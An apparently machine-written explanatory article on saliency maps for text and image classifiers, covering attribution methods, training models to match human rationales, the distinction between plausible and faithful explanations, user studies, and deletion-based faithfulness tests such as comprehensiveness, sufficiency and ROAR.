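# Saliency maps that match human explanations: whether they make predictions more reliable, and how their faithfulness is tested

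## What saliency maps are and why people want them to match human reasons

A saliency map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score meant to show how much that part influenced the model's output. In text, the parts are usually words or fragments of words (tokens), and in images they are pixels or regions. Saliency maps are also called feature attributions, and a procedure that computes one from a model is called an attribution method. Since 2017, several groups have trained models to produce maps that agree with the reasons people give for the same answers, expecting that a model that relies on the right evidence will make more reliable predictions.

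For example, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive the sentence "A slow start, but a wonderful film" and output "positive" with a probability of 0.94. The table shows an invented saliency map for that output next to the words a person highlighted to justify the label.

| | A | slow | start | but | a | wonderful | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
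| Person's highlights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is a human rationale: the words or regions a person marks as the reason for a label. Saliency alignment is the degree to which the map agrees with the rationale, and here it is partial. "Wonderful" has the highest score, but almost a third of the total goes to "film", which few readers would give as a reason for calling the review positive. The attribution method may be at fault, or the classifier may really use the word, because reviewers in its training data tended to write "film" when they were pleased and "movie" when they were not. Plausibility (how convincing a map is to people) and faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the output depended on) are separate properties.

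### Five ways to compute a map

In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's score for the label and xᵢ is the i-th part of the input. Language models turn each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, so xᵢ is a vector when the input is text. The text versions of the formulas follow *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020).

The input gradient is the slope of the score with respect to each part of the input, that is, how fast f would change if xᵢ changed slightly. For a word this slope is a vector, and the length of the vector is the word's entry in the map:

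sᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all words. Bastings and Filippova describe these as measuring sensitivity, which differs from how much a word contributed to the score. Suppose the score is f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (0, 2). The gradient is (3, 1), so the first feature ranks higher, although it added nothing to the score because its value is zero.

Input times gradient corrects for this by multiplying each slope by the value that was present:

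sᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ) · xᵢ

In the same example the map becomes (0, 2), which is exactly what each feature added. The entries are signed, so a word can count for or against the label. But deep networks are not linear, and this method, like the plain gradient, takes the slope at a single point. This leads to a problem called saturation: once a model is nearly certain, its output curve flattens and the slopes shrink towards zero, even for the words that made it certain.

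Integrated gradients is a response to saturation. The method starts from a baseline b, a neutral input such as a row of all-zero embeddings, and averages the slopes at m steps along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, each slope taken at b + (k/m)(x − b), for k = 1 to m

Let f(x) be the smaller of x and 1, and let x = 2. The slope at 2 is zero, so both of the simpler methods return zero. On the line from a baseline of 0 to 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½, so integrated gradients returns 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in f. With enough steps, the entries always add up to f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this property as completeness and puts the usual number of steps between 20 and 300. The drawback is that the map now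 depends on the choice of baseline.

Attention weights come from inside the model. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, builds up its representation of a text in layers, and within each layer it mixes information between words according to weights that sum to one:

sᵢ = αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is a relevance score that the network computes for word i. The model already calculates one weight per word, so using the weights as a map takes no extra computation. Bastings and Filippova argue against doing so because a weight describes one point in the computation, whereas gradients and occlusion take in the whole path from input to output. When a later layer assigns a weight to "film", the representation in that position may already contain information from "wonderful". A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights (heads), and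 someone has to choose which to use.

Occlusion needs no access to the model's insides. It removes one part of the input, typically by replacing it with zeros or a neutral token, and records how far the score falls:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without xᵢ)

Occlusion takes n + 1 runs of the model for a sentence of n words. With images, researchers usually blank out patches instead of single pixels. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, divided each picture into a 15 × 15 grid and removed one square at a time. Removing a word may make a sentence out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either one may barely change the score.

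### Different maps for the same prediction

These methods often disagree, and they can do so even when each is correct for the comparison it makes. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½ of the credit. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second changes along the path. Occlusion with zeros gives both features 1, because setting either one to zero makes the product zero.

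The differences are large on real models. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to a classifier of news sentences and compared the eleven top-scoring words from each. They compared rankings because 24 of the 25 practitioners they interviewed thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. The plain gradient and input times gradient shared 61% of their top words. When a word had to appear in both lists at the same rank, agreement fell below 10% for most pairs of methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) also reports low rank correlations between methods, especially on a transformer.

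Saliency methods also disagree with one another on recent models. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) ran five methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts by disease area. They compared each pair of methods' twenty highest-scoring tokens, dividing the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. The average was 0.27, or about eight or nine shared tokens out of twenty, though they tested only one abstract per category. In a film review example from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), one method picked out "engrossing" and "never boring", phrases a human reader would probably mark too. Attention and gradient baselines found such cues less consistently.

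So saliency alignment depends on both the model and the attribution method. The same classifier's saliency map can match a person's highlights under one method but not under another.

### Training a model to match

People want saliency maps to match human explanations for two reasons. The first is to give users explanations they find plausible. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) argues that such explanations matter especially in medicine, and proposes training models on expert rationales to produce them. The second is to check whether a model has learned a label for the right reasons or depends on shortcuts, a use of rationales that Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*.

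A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Viviano and colleagues built a clear example, in which a network had to tell whether an image contained one small cross or two. Every training image also had a box in a bottom corner, on the left if there was one cross and on the right if there were two. Finding the box is easier than counting crosses, and an ordinary network learned to use the box. The researchers swapped the corners in the validation images, and the network's answers were systematically wrong. The swap is an extreme form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. A saliency map might expose such a shortcut by highlighting the corner, and a natural next step is to penalise the model whenever its map does so.

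That penalty is the alignment loss. In the general form given by Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, training minimises

total loss = task loss + λ × mismatch(saliency map, human rationale)

The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions. The mismatch can be any measure of distance between the two rows of numbers, such as the mean absolute difference. Training uses the slope of the whole expression, so the attribution method has to be differentiable. It also has to take little compute, because the map changes at every step. Attention weights and gradients meet both requirements. People supply rationales only for the training data, and the model works without them at test time.

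In the film example, the absolute differences between the two rows of the table add up to 1.18, or about 0.17 per word. The task loss for a correct answer given with probability 0.94 is −ln 0.94, about 0.06. With λ = 1, the total loss is therefore 0.23, most of it from the mismatch, and moving score from "film" to "wonderful" can reduce it more than raising the model's confidence can. With λ = 0.1, the mismatch contributes under 0.02, and the task loss makes up most of the total. With λ = 0, the model trains on the task loss alone. A very large λ makes the task loss negligible, so the model can produce maps that match human explanations while classifying badly.

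The general formula leaves many choices open, as an example from hate speech detection shows. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) turned annotators' highlights into a mask of ones and zeros, keeping each token that at least half of the annotators had marked. Their map was the attention from a special summary token to every other token, in one head of one layer. They penalised the squared difference between the map and the mask only for posts labelled offensive or hateful, and tried values of λ from 0 to 100 before settling on 10 for the main experiments. Attention weights sum to one, so no map can equal a mask with several ones, and the penalty never reaches zero for such a post. Ferreira and colleagues avoid this by dividing the mask by the number of highlighted tokens. Such choices change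 the size of the mismatch term, so a value of λ from one experiment means little in another.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that correcting a model's explanations would correct the model took its current form in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Drucker and LeCun had penalised large input gradients in 1992, whichever inputs they belonged to, and Zaidan and colleagues had trained text classifiers on annotators' rationales in 2007. *Right for the Right Reasons* combined the two approaches. Its motivating example was a model for pneumonia patients, which had learned that asthma lowers the risk of readmission to hospital. This was true in the records because patients with asthma had received better care from the start, but it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide who gets care.

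Their method asks an expert to mark what is irrelevant. For each training example a mask A has a 1 at every feature that should not matter, and the loss gains the term

λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability the model gives to class k. The term grows when the output is sensitive to a marked feature and ignores unmarked ones. Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, demanding large gradients on relevant features, and rejected it: gradients on relevant features ought to be small when the model is far from any decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

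The best-known test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A small network reached 96% accuracy on the ordinary test images. The researchers then made Decoy MNIST by adding a grey 4 × 4 square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit (255 − 25 × the digit, so a 3 always came with shade 180), but in the test images the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, while test accuracy fell to 55%. Test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary images when the squares were marked as irrelevant and the penalty was switched on.

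For a second dataset, the researchers added four measurements of iris flowers to records of breast tumours, so that either set of features could predict the label. Average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. Models trained with a penalty on the flower features did almost equally well with and without them.

Choosing λ is difficult, and every later experiment has the same problem. Researchers normally pick the value that gives the best accuracy on held-out validation data, but validation data from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal. Being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but at much higher values the network did no better than random guessing.

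These results are convincing for a narrow situation, in which the researchers had planted the shortcut, knew exactly where it was, and tested on data where it failed. A human rationale provides much weaker information. If someone highlights only "wonderful", treating every other word as irrelevant would also penalise the use of "slow" and "but", which a good sentiment classifier needs. Ross and colleagues' argument that constraining explanations will change a model's behaviour also depends on the explanations describing that behaviour faithfully. They define a model as right for the right reasons if its rules both generalise well and agree with expert knowledge, but whether agreement with expert knowledge makes the rules generalise well is an empirical question.

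### What "more reliable" can mean

Papers on alignment training use "reliable", "robust" and "trustworthy" to mean at least three things. The most modest is higher accuracy on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training set. There is no strong reason to expect this from removing shortcuts, because shortcuts work on familiar data. If the grey squares in the Decoy MNIST test images had still indicated the digit, as they did in training, the misled network would presumably have beaten the corrected one. Rationales could still improve accuracy on familiar data by pointing a model to the useful words when it has few training examples.

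Ross and colleagues measured higher accuracy under distribution shift, and most later researchers hope for the same. In a typical test for text, researchers train a classifier on short sentences from film reviews and then try it on Yelp or Amazon reviews. According to Ferreira and colleagues, earlier authors who saw gains in such tests thought the classifier was relying more on the words people highlight. The reasoning is that "wonderful" means much the same on every site, while the habits of one site's reviewers do not carry over.

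The third meaning concerns single predictions. A doctor looking at one abstract or scan wants to know whether to believe the model's output for it, and average accuracy is of limited help. If maps on correct predictions tended to look different from maps on wrong ones, the map could serve as a warning. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues suggest a similar check, using agreement between attribution methods instead of agreement with a person. Their model recognised 86% of the abstracts on tumours but only 6% of those in a vague "general" category. They examined one abstract from each category, and the average overlap between methods was 0.34 on the tumour abstract and 0.17 on the general one. The model had classified both correctly, however, so the lower overlap did not indicate an error. Such a warning also requires maps that vary with the quality of the prediction, and a model trained to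 produce human-looking maps for every input could lose that variation even as its average accuracy improved.

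## The difference between plausible and faithful explanations

The usual definitions of plausibility and faithfulness come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on evaluating explanations of language-processing models. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

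Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. Researchers either ask people how reasonable a map looks or compute its overlap with a human rationale. A common score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of words or pixels marked in both the map and the rationale divided by the number marked in either. If a map marks "wonderful" and "film" and the person marks only "wonderful", the IoU is ½.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether a map is faithful, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the map. They also reject tests that rely on the correct labels, because a method should explain wrong predictions as faithfully as right ones.

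There is no agreed formal account of a model's "true reasoning process", so tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that gives such models different maps is unfaithful. The second is that a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so two nearly identical reviews with the same output should get similar maps. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. This last assumption underlies comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed and when only those words are kept, respectively. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and the model f = x₁x₂ violates it because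 each feature's contribution depends on the other feature.

Every method would fail such tests if they were applied strictly. Seven scores for a seven-word review cannot record everything a large network does with the words, so the map will not match the model's behavior on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough for only some kinds of input within one task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view for written descriptions of a network's internal activity.

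*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that faithfulness alone is not enough, because people also read intentions into the steps that produced an output. Jacovi and Goldberg call this social attribution, and distinguish it from causal attribution, which is an account of the steps themselves. Someone who sees "wonderful" highlighted in a review may suppose that the model summarised the review and then judged the summary, or that it reached a verdict and then looked for evidence. They call a faithful explanation "human-aligned" if the model also behaves as the reader supposes.

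### The four combinations

A map can have both properties, either one, or neither.

In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) explained a sentiment classifier with SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. In one positive review, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. This map is plausible, and it is also faithful if the classifier really depended on the words to that extent. But it describes only one output, so it can't show that the model always gives strongly positive words high scores and ignores words like "for". In the rest of the data, Zhou and colleagues found that words more positive than "memorable" scored at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, and that more than a third of the common function words had scores that were not negligible.

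A saliency map can be faithful but implausible. For the network that used a box in the corner instead of counting crosses, a faithful map has to highlight the corner, which looks wrong to anyone who knows the task. A method that moved the highlight onto the crosses without changing the network would hide the shortcut.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a sentiment classifier responds only to the word "film", and a second network, trained on people's highlights, produces the classifier's saliency maps. For "A slow start, but a wonderful film", the second network would highlight "wonderful", although deleting that word wouldn't change the classifier's output. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the combination of plausible and unfaithful potentially the most dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation,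 and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The punctuation maps are neither plausible nor faithful. Yet people would make better decisions with this system, because they would learn to distrust predictions with strange maps. Better decisions by users are therefore not evidence that the maps are faithful.

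### From a matching map to a reliable prediction

The argument that saliency alignment makes a model more reliable needs four premises:

1. The map matches the human rationale.
2. The map is faithful to the model.
3. The model uses the highlighted parts as a person would, and does not merely depend on the same places.
4. The parts that people mark stay predictive when the data change.

An alignment loss acts directly only on the first premise. The others may or may not come with it.

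There is rarely a single human rationale for a saliency map to match. *LiTEx* (2025) describes a check on 201 items from e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators had highlighted the words that justify each label. Two new annotators saw the label and a written explanation, then marked the words again. Their average overlap with each other, measured as intersection over union, was 0.89, but their overlap with the original highlights was only 0.66 and 0.71. A study could collect several rationales for each input and compare how well the model agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. The way a map is drawn also affects whether people see a match. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether maps fitted the objects in photographs. Participants accepted maps that spread beyond the object more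 readily than maps that covered too little of it, and their answers changed with the style of drawing.

Premise 2 can fail because of the training. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *The XAI alignment problem*, point out that if nothing forces a method's explanations to be truthful, optimising them for plausibility can produce maps that resemble human explanations but have little to do with how the model decides. Agreement with the human rationale cannot reveal this, because training optimised for that agreement. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or its input, for instance by removing the highlighted words, or build a model that is known to use particular evidence.

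The main objection to premise 3 is that a map shows where the evidence is but not how the model uses it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a brain scan with a highlighted region and a predicted tumour grade. A doctor has to supply the reasoning that the region shows tumour enhancement and that enhancement indicates a high grade. The model may have used something else in the same region.

Jacovi and Goldberg found a similar gap in text classifiers that work in two stages. A selector picks out some words, called the highlight, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlight faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could highlight the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one, and the predictor could get the label from the position. To test for such a signal, Jacovi and Goldberg trained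 another network to recover the model's decision from the pattern of highlights alone. On IMDB film reviews, it succeeded 69% of the time for one two-stage model and 54% for another, against 50% for guessing. The design of these models allows the predictors to use the pattern, but this result does not prove that they did.

Another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples applies directly to alignment training. A reviewer likes a film about the history of Iran but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative because of that word. But its training rewards highlights that look human, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The reader sees only "disappointed" and thinks the model made an understandable mistake. Jacovi and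 Goldberg propose having the model classify the full text first and then find a highlight that gives the same label by itself. Such a highlight is supporting evidence, though not necessarily all of the evidence. One could test premise 3 by editing the highlighted words, for example by changing "disappointed" to "not disappointed", and comparing the change in the model's output with the change in people's judgements.

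Premise 4 could be false even for a model that satisfies the other three. People mark words to justify a label, and Kamp and colleagues ask whether those words contain enough information for a model to learn from. A rationale also may not describe what led the person to the label. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. The same word can also be praise in one source and a complaint in another, as when "unpredictable" describes a thriller or a car's steering. Researchers could train one classifier on only the marked words and another on the same number of unmarked words, then compare how much accuracy each loses on reviews from a different site.

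An implausible map also does not show that a model's predictions are unreliable. Jin and colleagues mention that a model could learn a real link between tumour grade and tissue outside the tumour. Doctors do not yet know of such a link, so the model's maps would look wrong to them, but its predictions could be reliable.

### How people judge saliency maps

Matching maps can make single predictions more trustworthy only if people can use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Early results were poor. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier, where the researchers knew the answer. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were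 right.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, directly tested how well people detect a classifier's errors. They showed 320 laypeople an image, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a map, which came from one of three methods. Grad-CAM uses gradients late in the network to draw a coarse heatmap, and Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best support the label. The third method uses a separate network to find the main object in a picture, without using the classifier. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the images, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it.

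| Shown with the image and label | Everyday images: correct answers | Dog breeds: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant. Maps did better when the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, with accuracy rising from 85% with the confidence score alone to as much as 89% with a map. But the maps made without the classifier also raised accuracy, so people may simply have benefited from having the main object pointed out. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the maps' plausibility by how well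 they overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Among images the classifier had labelled correctly, this overlap was at best weakly correlated with participants' accuracy (0.22), and in most comparisons the two were almost unrelated. Eleven machine-learning researchers took a similar test, and the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, compared with 77% for the six who saw similar training images.

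Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies with 50 people in each. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for bird photographs believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. In another task, they saw four maps, each for a different possible label, and had to pick the one for the correct label. They picked the right map 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right but 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers hid the birds' names so that participants could not use what they knew about each species. In a similar but smaller survey with animals, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, found that people chose the right map 43.9% of the time with the best of nine methods.

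The wider literature is more mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared showing a map with showing no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect on at least one outcome; a single study could report all three. People tended to assume that the model was correct when its map highlighted informative areas. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for biases or bugs in a model.

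Even that use may depend on knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a study in which only some practitioners learned beforehand which shortcuts a model might use. It concludes from this study and from computational tests that maps can reveal a visible shortcut if the practitioner already knows about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this, arguing that some methods can reveal unknown shortcuts too.

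Experiments reported in 2025 and 2026 have not settled the matter. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who saw saliency maps alongside other explanations were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without maps, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.09). *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an earlier study of sentiment classification and estimated how much people could gain from the explanations beyond the information they already had. The gain was close to zero for all but one type of explanation on one dataset.

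*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. One group trained with real saliency maps, another with no maps, and a third with maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. The third group did worse than the group without maps. This need not conflict with the findings of Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants had to decide whether a label fitted a picture. A map of the main object can help people do that even if it misrepresents the classifier.

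Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the accuracy of the maps. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes by whether a short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap either covered this stretch completely or was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight fell on it. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves.

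| Highlight in the right place | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The difference between the top two rows was inconclusive, but accuracy clearly fell between the 100% and 70% conditions. Correct maps did not guarantee understanding either: fewer than half of the people who saw them reached 80% accuracy, and only about half of those could name the rule. Participants' own sense of understanding was unreliable. In the 70% and 55% conditions, where predictions were close to guesswork, 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct maps.

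The simulated AI never made mistakes, so an accurate map of its behaviour was also an accurate map of the task. Baer and colleagues leave open what happens when people see a map that fits the task but not the AI's behaviour. An alignment loss risks producing such a map.

### Plausibility as a goal

Plausible explanations are still worth wanting, because readers have to be able to make sense of an explanation. In an earlier study that Jin and colleagues describe, neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed some important regions to maps that included unexpected ones, because the unexpected regions were confusing. But highlighting sensible parts may not be enough. Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that detects fake reviews, disliked word highlights. One asked for a short note beside each highlight explaining why it was relevant.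 Jin and colleagues likewise recommend explanations in a form that people can follow, though the content may differ from what a person would have said.

Written explanations that quote their evidence may also give readers something to check. In a fact-checking experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people did not rely more on wrong advice with such explanations than with no explanation.

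Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using plausibility as a measure of correctness because someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, while building a system to be plausible favors explanations that justify it. When the model is wrong, a persuasive map makes the error closer to deception, which is why they regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem.

Jin and colleagues add a practical objection. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its training has made every map convincing. A user who trusts convincing maps will accept every prediction, so the user and model together will also be right 80% of the time. They therefore require that explanations truthfully reflect the model's decision process and that their plausibility indicate the quality of the decision. The imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong would meet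 the second requirement but not the first.

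## Tests that remove the highlighted words

If the highlighted words drove a model's output, deleting them should change that output. Most automatic tests of faithfulness build on this idea, and they need neither a human rationale nor the correct label. For text, the two standard scores come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its chosen label for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then, keeping to that same label throughout,

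comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words takes away words the model relied on, and low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone are enough for the prediction. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident in its original prediction after words were removed.

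In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A truly wonderful film" a 0.90 probability of being positive. Map A highlights "wonderful" and map B highlights "film".

| | Map A ("wonderful") | Map B ("film") |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Highlighted word removed | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Highlighted word alone | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
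| Sufficiency | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |

Map A does better on both scores. If the classifier had depended on "film" instead, map B would have scored better, however odd it looked to a reader. The two scores can also conflict, such as when a review contains two words of praise and either would be enough for the prediction.

A real saliency map scores every word, so the tester has to choose how many count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues averaged each test score over five cut-offs: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also tested maps of random numbers, because removing any words tends to lower a model's confidence. The table gives their results for a classifier of film reviews. LIME deletes random sets of words many times and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The agreement column shows how well each map ranks the words people marked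 above the rest.

| Map | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three real methods rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness. But on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, LIME came first on both. LIME may also have an advantage in this kind of test because it builds its maps by deleting words. DeYoung and colleagues offered their scores as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

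### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who work with images usually plot a whole curve. *RISE* (2018) introduced the two common versions. For a deletion curve, researchers remove pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plot the model's confidence against the fraction removed. If the map is faithful, confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, they start from an empty image and add pixels in the same order. Confidence should then rise early, making the area large.

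The same can be done with the four words of the invented review. Map A ranks them "wonderful", "film", "truly", "A", and map B ranks them "film", "A", "truly", "wonderful".

| Words removed | Confidence, map A | Confidence, map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the points joined by straight lines and the total width set to 1, the area under the deletion curve is 0.41 for map A and 0.80 for map B. An insertion curve would start at 0.30, the score of the empty text, and after one word it would reach 0.85 with map A but only 0.55 with map B. Comprehensiveness is the drop from the full-text score at one point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency is the shortfall from that score at one point on the insertion curve.

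The curves can show that a model relies on a small part of its input. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a case where covering about 4% of an image's pixels, chosen by a saliency map, changed the predicted label. Researchers have also adapted the curves to object detectors (*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, 2020) and generated text (*Tracing the Evidence*, 2026).

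Testers cannot simply delete pixels, because every part of an image must have some colour. They fill the gaps with black, an average colour or random colours, and often start the insertion curve from a blurred copy. Each choice defines "absent" differently. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they made.

### Inputs the model has never seen

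In the invented example, removing "wonderful" leaves the ungrammatical "A truly film" and lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40. "Film" alone scores 0.55, so adding the fairly neutral words "a" and "truly" lowers the score. Part of the drop from 0.90 may therefore come from the broken grammar rather than the missing praise, and comprehensiveness cannot separate the two effects.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand categories, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A network that recognised 76.68% of the intact photographs recognised 0.5% of the damaged ones. They then trained new networks of the same design on photographs damaged in the same way, and these recognised 63.53%. Most of the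 useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because they were unlike the ones it was trained on.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept the worry but think this statement of it is too weak. They point out that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. A model for which such inputs were familiar would be a different model. Their own objection is that the model never learned how to respond to these inputs, so its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. People expect a saliency map to reflect what the model learned from data.

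Their example is a model that classifies single words by sentiment. To test a word, it is replaced with the mask token, a placeholder that language models of this type use in their early training. Every word's comprehensiveness, the drop in the model's output after the swap, then depends on the output for the placeholder, which no example in the sentiment data influenced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two copies of the model differ only in their random starting weights. Both give "wonderful" a score of 0.95, but the placeholder scores 0.50 in one copy and 0.85 in the other. The comprehensiveness of "wonderful" is then 0.45 in the first copy and 0.10 in the second, although both have learned the same thing about the word.

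### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images and measure the networks' accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after random removal, the pixels that the map scored highest were informative.

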